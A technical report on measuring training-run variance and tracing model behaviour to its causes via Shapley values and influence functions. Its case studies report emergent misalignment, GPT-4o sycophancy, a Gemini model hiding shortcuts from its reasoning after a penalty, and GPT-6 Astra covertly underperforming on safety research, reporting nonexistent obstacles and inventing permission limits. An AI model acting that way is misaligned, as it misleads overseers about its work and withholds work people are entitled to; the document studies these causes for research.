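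The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An exact calculation for a t-test gives 64 seeds per method, or 128 runs in total. With three seeds per method, the researcher would detect the gain less than 10% of the time. Detecting larger gains takes fewer runs, about 17 per method for 2 points and 6 for 4 points. If the researcher tested 19 new methods with a Bonferroni correction, detecting a 1-point gain would take about 119 seeds per method.

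At the speeds Li reports, 128 DPO runs would take about 43 processor hours at 1.5 billion parameters and 770 at 7 billion. The larger test would cost about $2,300, which many groups could afford, but not for every small change to a loss.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher trains both methods with the same seeds and analyses the difference for each seed. If the two methods' scores correlate at 0.9 across seeds, the standard deviation of the difference is $2\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}$, or 0.89 points, and about nine pairs of runs are enough. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a variant of GRPO beat the original by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three paired seeds, although each method's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Pairing does not help if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across seeds.

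Measuring how much results vary between training runs requires training the model again, not just sampling more answers from a finished one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation. *SHARD* (2026) resampled answers because retraining every model was too expensive, and acknowledges that this does not measure variation between training runs.

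### What others need to know

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks, along with the release of code, prompts and model outputs. The problems in the other studies suggest a longer list. To let others repeat and judge a result, a report should give:

- the exact starting checkpoint, the training data after filtering, and every setting of the loss and the training procedure, including defaults
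- what the seed controls, with a check that two seeds produce different models
- the score of every training run, with the number of training seeds separate from the number of sampling seeds
- how many methods, settings and checkpoints the researchers tried, and how they chose the ones they report
- how much effort went into tuning the baseline
- the hardware, software versions, test prompts, sampling settings, scoring rules and judge model

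Scores for parts of a test are useful too, because an average can hide differences. In *CaveBench* (2026), two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall, but one scored 57% and the other 55% on questions involving four events. If the researchers also publish the models' answers, others can apply a different scoring rule without training any models.

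## Why behaviour is hard to trace to a cause

Even a behaviour that appears in every repeated run may not have a single cause. If two ingredients interact, the effect attributed to each can depend on which one the developer changed first.

### Credit that depends on the order

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested 20 combinations of training data and loss. On the June questions, Llama gained 1.10 points from off-policy data with the DPO loss and 7.65 points from CLAIR data with the APO-zero loss, a difference of 6.55 points. To divide this difference between the data and the loss, a developer can change one at a time.

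Llama gained 1.10 points with the off-policy data and DPO, and 7.65 points with CLAIR and APO-zero. Changing the data first lowers the gain to 0.55 points, and then changing the loss raises it to 7.65. Changing the loss first lowers the gain to 0.80 points, and then changing the data raises it to 7.65.

| Order | Credit to the data | Credit to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then loss | −0.55 | +7.10 |
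| Loss first, then data | +6.85 | −0.30 |
| Average of the two | +3.15 | +3.40 |

Whichever ingredient the developer changes second gets all the credit. The last row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. The shares always add up to the total, and an ingredient that never changes the result gets nothing. With two ingredients, each one's share is its effect when changed alone plus half of the interaction. The interaction is 7.65 − 0.55 − 0.80 + 1.10, or 7.40 points, so the data get −0.55 + 3.70 and the loss gets −0.30 + 3.70.

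The average is fair, but it is a poor guide to what an engineer should do. Someone who reads that better data were worth 3.15 points might change only the data and lose 0.55 points. The average does not show that neither change helps without the other, which is more useful to know.

The shares also depend on the starting combination. If the developer had started with Stronger Preferred and DPO and ended with the same combination, the data would account for 7.45 points and the loss for 5.20. On the August questions, the original move gained only 1.65 points, of which the data account for 1.03 and the loss for 0.63. The original move's June shares differ by 0.25 points, which is the difference between the scores of the two intermediate combinations. With one run of each, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

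Adding the starting model and the training procedure would bring the number of factors to four, giving 24 possible orders and 16 combinations to train, not counting repeat runs. Tracing behaviour to individual training examples is far harder, because even 20 examples have over a million subsets.

### From retraining to gradients

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing thousands of examples this way takes thousands of training runs. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods, including Shapley values for examples, now require too much compute even for small models.

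Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how removing a training example would affect a model, without retraining it. Let $L$ be the average training loss, $\ell(z)$ the loss on example $z$, and $\phi$ a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The derivation has three steps.

1. Give $z$ a small extra weight $w$. At the new minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero: $\nabla L + w\,\nabla \ell(z) = 0$.
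2. Differentiate with respect to $w$ at $w = 0$. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ (the Hessian), this gives $d\theta/dw = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z)$, the direction in which the parameters move.
3. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

An average is the simplest case. With half the squared error as the loss, the number that best fits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is their mean, 4. Here $H$ is 1 and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10, or −6, so its influence on the fitted value is +6. Removing this one example of five means setting $w$ to −1/5, so the formula predicts a fall of 1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual fall is 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size because it is accurate only for small changes, and removing a fifth of the data is a large one.

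For a model with a million trainable parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC, a common method, approximates it using much smaller matrices. Gradient similarity simplifies further by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix. The score is then $-\nabla\phi^\top\nabla\ell(z)$, which is how fast the behaviour would change if the model took one step of gradient descent on $z$. Many researchers also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, so that examples with large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

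The derivation of all these scores assumes that training reached a minimum, which rarely happens with language models. The scores also treat examples one at a time. If either of two near-identical examples is enough to teach a behaviour, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing both may eliminate the behaviour. Researchers therefore check a ranking by removing a group of highly ranked examples, retraining, and comparing the result with that of removing a random group.

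### Which bad advice does the harm

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made this check for emergent misalignment, the broad harm that can follow narrow training. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They also used bad advice about cars and education. A judge model scored ten answers to each of 44 questions on a scale from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned.

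The behaviour was measured by weighting each answer's gradient by how far its score lay from the average for that question. This removes whatever all the answers have in common, such as being in English. A fifth of the career advice was then removed, and the model was retrained with 12 seeds for each test. WildGuard, which the table compares with influence, is a separate model that classifies text as harmful or safe.

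| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| The 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Filtering by influence could either raise or lower misalignment, while random removal had no effect. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC. The ranking also predicted misalignment across its whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential produced about 20 points less.

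The model was still misaligned 40% of the time without the most influential fifth of the examples, so that fifth was not the only cause. Training on a random 5% of the examples caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. Many small subsets are therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and no single one of them is necessary. A developer could not remove the behaviour by finding and deleting a few bad examples.

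Part of the difference may also come from how well each example teaches the task itself. Models trained on only the least influential fifth of the data gave bad advice on the training topic just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on all of it.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten Qwen and Llama models. All became misaligned, and for each of them, removing the most influential fifth of the examples gave a better-aligned model than removing the least influential fifth. However, the models disagreed about which examples were most influential. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other topics it was sometimes negative. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores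 usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with Olmo's own.

Influence therefore depends on both the example and the model, much like Razin and colleagues' CHES score. A developer can't look up harmful examples in a list that someone else made with a different model.

The scores also don't explain why an example matters. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for features such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings worked less well than selecting them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation and that the method can't detect interactions between kinds of example.

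### Influence on a concept

An influence score depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. Researchers usually define it as the probability of one particular answer, so the score also reflects everything else that the answer mentions. Kowal and colleagues describe a model that recommends violent revenge and mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law in passing. The training examples that influence functions ranked highest for this answer were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

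Their alternative measures influence on a concept. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's internal state that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". Concept influence keeps the formula above but defines the behaviour as the strength of that trait:

$$\phi(\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

where $a(x;\theta)$ is the model's internal state on a test prompt $x$. For the revenge answer, this ranked examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression highest. Kowal and colleagues also show that two simpler methods are rough approximations of concept influence. The times below are for 1,000 examples, and the first two leave out the cost of estimating the inverse Hessian.

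| Method | What it computes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of an example on an answer | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | Effect of an example on a trait | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much more of the trait the training response shows than the model's own response | 142 |
| Vector filter | How much of the trait the training response shows | 57 |

The methods were tested on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, by removing the examples they ranked highly and retraining. Concept influence did best on all four. The methods that use little compute did well when the flawed data resembled the behaviour, as with extreme opinions. On mathematics problems containing mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour. A method that compares examples with the behaviour can miss a cause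 that has little in common with its effect, and people are least likely to find that kind of cause by reading the data.

On real conversations, though, the vector filter was the most useful of the four. Training a Qwen base model on the whole OpenAssistant collection raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8.

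Influence functions and concept influence both passed the retraining check, but the scores they gave the examples correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four flawed datasets. The check can therefore show that a ranking of examples is useful without showing that it has found the true causes, since several groups of examples may have a similar effect.

### A planted behaviour

To test whether attribution finds the right cause, a researcher must already know the cause. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause during reinforcement learning, where the model's own responses are the training examples. The accompanying software, BehaviorTrace, lets others run the same tests.

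Nautiyal first used ten supervised examples to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a weak association between two invented words, "frobnitz" in the prompt and "QZXBT" in the response. The model then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The responses that received the bonus are the known cause.

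An earlier, closely matched experiment is evidence that the boosted responses caused the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. However, the bonus in that experiment applied throughout training.

Nautiyal first ranked whole training steps. The targeted methods compared each step's gradient with the gradient of producing the planted word. A control ranked steps only by the size of their gradients. The upper part of the table gives the share of top-ranked responses that had received the bonus.

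| Test | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: similarity to the behaviour | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Steps: gradient size only | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Steps: chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Single responses: similarity to the behaviour | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Single responses: gradient size only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The targeted methods scored more than four times chance, but this is weak evidence that they work, since the control also scored well. The control did so because a group with equal rewards produces no gradient under GRPO, and most groups would have had equal rewards without the bonus. Giving the bonus to one response in a group makes the rewards unequal, which produces a gradient. A large gradient therefore indicates that the bonus was active, whatever the behaviour was. Among the early steps that produced a gradient, every method was within about three percentage points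 of chance.

Ranking steps can't separate the responses within a step, so Nautiyal also computed a gradient for each response. The lower part of the table shows how often each method ranked a response with the planted word above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance. Similarity to the behaviour beat chance on two seeds, and gradient size beat chance on a different pair. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the seed-1 model without retraining it, the similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. Whether a single run of the test appeared to succeed could therefore depend on the seed and the sampled responses.

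These scores include a correction for fluency, which is the probability the model assigns to its own response. By this stage, the model used the planted word in 82% to 93% of its responses, so a response without it was unusual. Before the correction, fluency alone identified the responses with the word at least as well as any gradient method.

One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient of the planted word alone, not the whole response, pointed in a similar direction to the behaviour's gradient, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30. The similarity appeared only when Nautiyal measured the behaviour's gradient where the word occurred in real responses. It was near zero or negative when the word was placed artificially at the start of a reply. Attribution to individual words may therefore work better than attribution to whole responses.

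The study is small, with one author, one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one planted token. The response-level test used a single checkpoint and newly generated responses, because the training logs hadn't kept the original text. A simple text search would also find the planted token, so the experiment can show that a method fails on an easy case but not how it would do on a harder one. Sycophancy is probably a harder case. Nautiyal points out that the study of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 found the cause spread across the preference data, so a filter could not remove it without discarding much of the dataset.

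### An update made of many changes

Developers of commercial models usually change several things at once, and they have to look for the cause of a behaviour after users have encountered it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

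A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. The company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

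Suppose the main reward for an honest reply is 1 point higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 points after one change and by 0.2 after two, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after all three. A developer who adds the changes one at a time will blame whichever came last, but the Shapley value assigns all three equal responsibility.

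Because the earlier version behaved better, the rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it can't show which part of the update was responsible. The separate tests might have helped, but none of them measured sycophancy, because OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. Its other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

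To find out how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to train and test a version of the model with each combination of changes. The three changes it named would require eight versions. It reports no such experiment and calls its explanation an early assessment. That explanation is plausible and fits the evidence, but the evidence would also fit one in which the thumbs-up reward caused nearly all of the sycophancy.

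### A penalty in the wrong place

Google could trace a behaviour more easily because it knew of one specific error. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

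The penalty was underspecified in the same way as a preference pair. A model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked.

A diagnosis was possible partly because the error was a single, known change to the training signal with a predictable result, since penalising a sentence makes the model less likely to write it. There was also a way to detect shortcuts that the model did not mention, using evidence from outside its written reasoning. OpenAI had neither advantage in 2025, because it had changed several things and had not measured sycophancy. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training the same model with and without the penalty, on several seeds,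 would show how much of the increase the penalty caused.

### Less work on safety research

The most thorough of the three investigations did not find a definite cause. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The Chinese technology site ITHome summarises in detail how OpenAI looked for the cause in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026).

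OpenAI confirmed the effect by writing pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. Because the tasks were otherwise identical, the framing must have caused the difference in Astra's results, but the experiment doesn't show which part of training made Astra respond to it.

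When OpenAI left out open refusals, the gap fell only to 5 points. Also leaving out cases where the model's written reasoning showed an intention to hold back reduced it to 4.7. When OpenAI left out every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Instructing the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. But the evidence from the reasoning is correlational, because the doubts arose during the tasks and may have been more common on tasks where the model would have done badly anyway.

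The search then turned to training, where ITHome reports three findings:

- The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points during it.
- In some tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning gave better marks to quietly doing less than to refusing openly or doing the whole task.
- Training on one supervised dataset made a model more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work for safety reasons.

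Each finding suggests a possible cause, but none is enough to establish it. The growth of the gap shows when the behaviour appeared, much as gradient size did in Nautiyal's experiment, but not which of the many things that happen during reinforcement learning caused it. A grader that prefers the behaviour could have taught it, but OpenAI could not establish that it did. Further experiments also failed to show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour.

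OpenAI came closest to a direct test when it subtracted the parameter change produced by the dataset from the finished model. Astra then did better on the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. This does not prove that the dataset caused the gap, because the subtraction might have removed a general tendency towards caution that came from several sources. OpenAI did not treat the result as conclusive either, because subtracting the parameter change is not the same as training without the dataset.

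The dataset and the grader may also have acted together. The supervised data could have made the model slightly inclined to hold back, and the grader could have rewarded it whenever it did, just as Nautiyal's ten examples created a weak association that the bonus then strengthened. In that case, testing either one alone would show little effect. A direct test would repeat Astra's later training with both, with only the dataset, with only the grader, and with neither, and repeat all four runs with other seeds. For a model of this size, that would take far more compute than the 128 small runs needed to confirm a 1-point gain in school mathematics.
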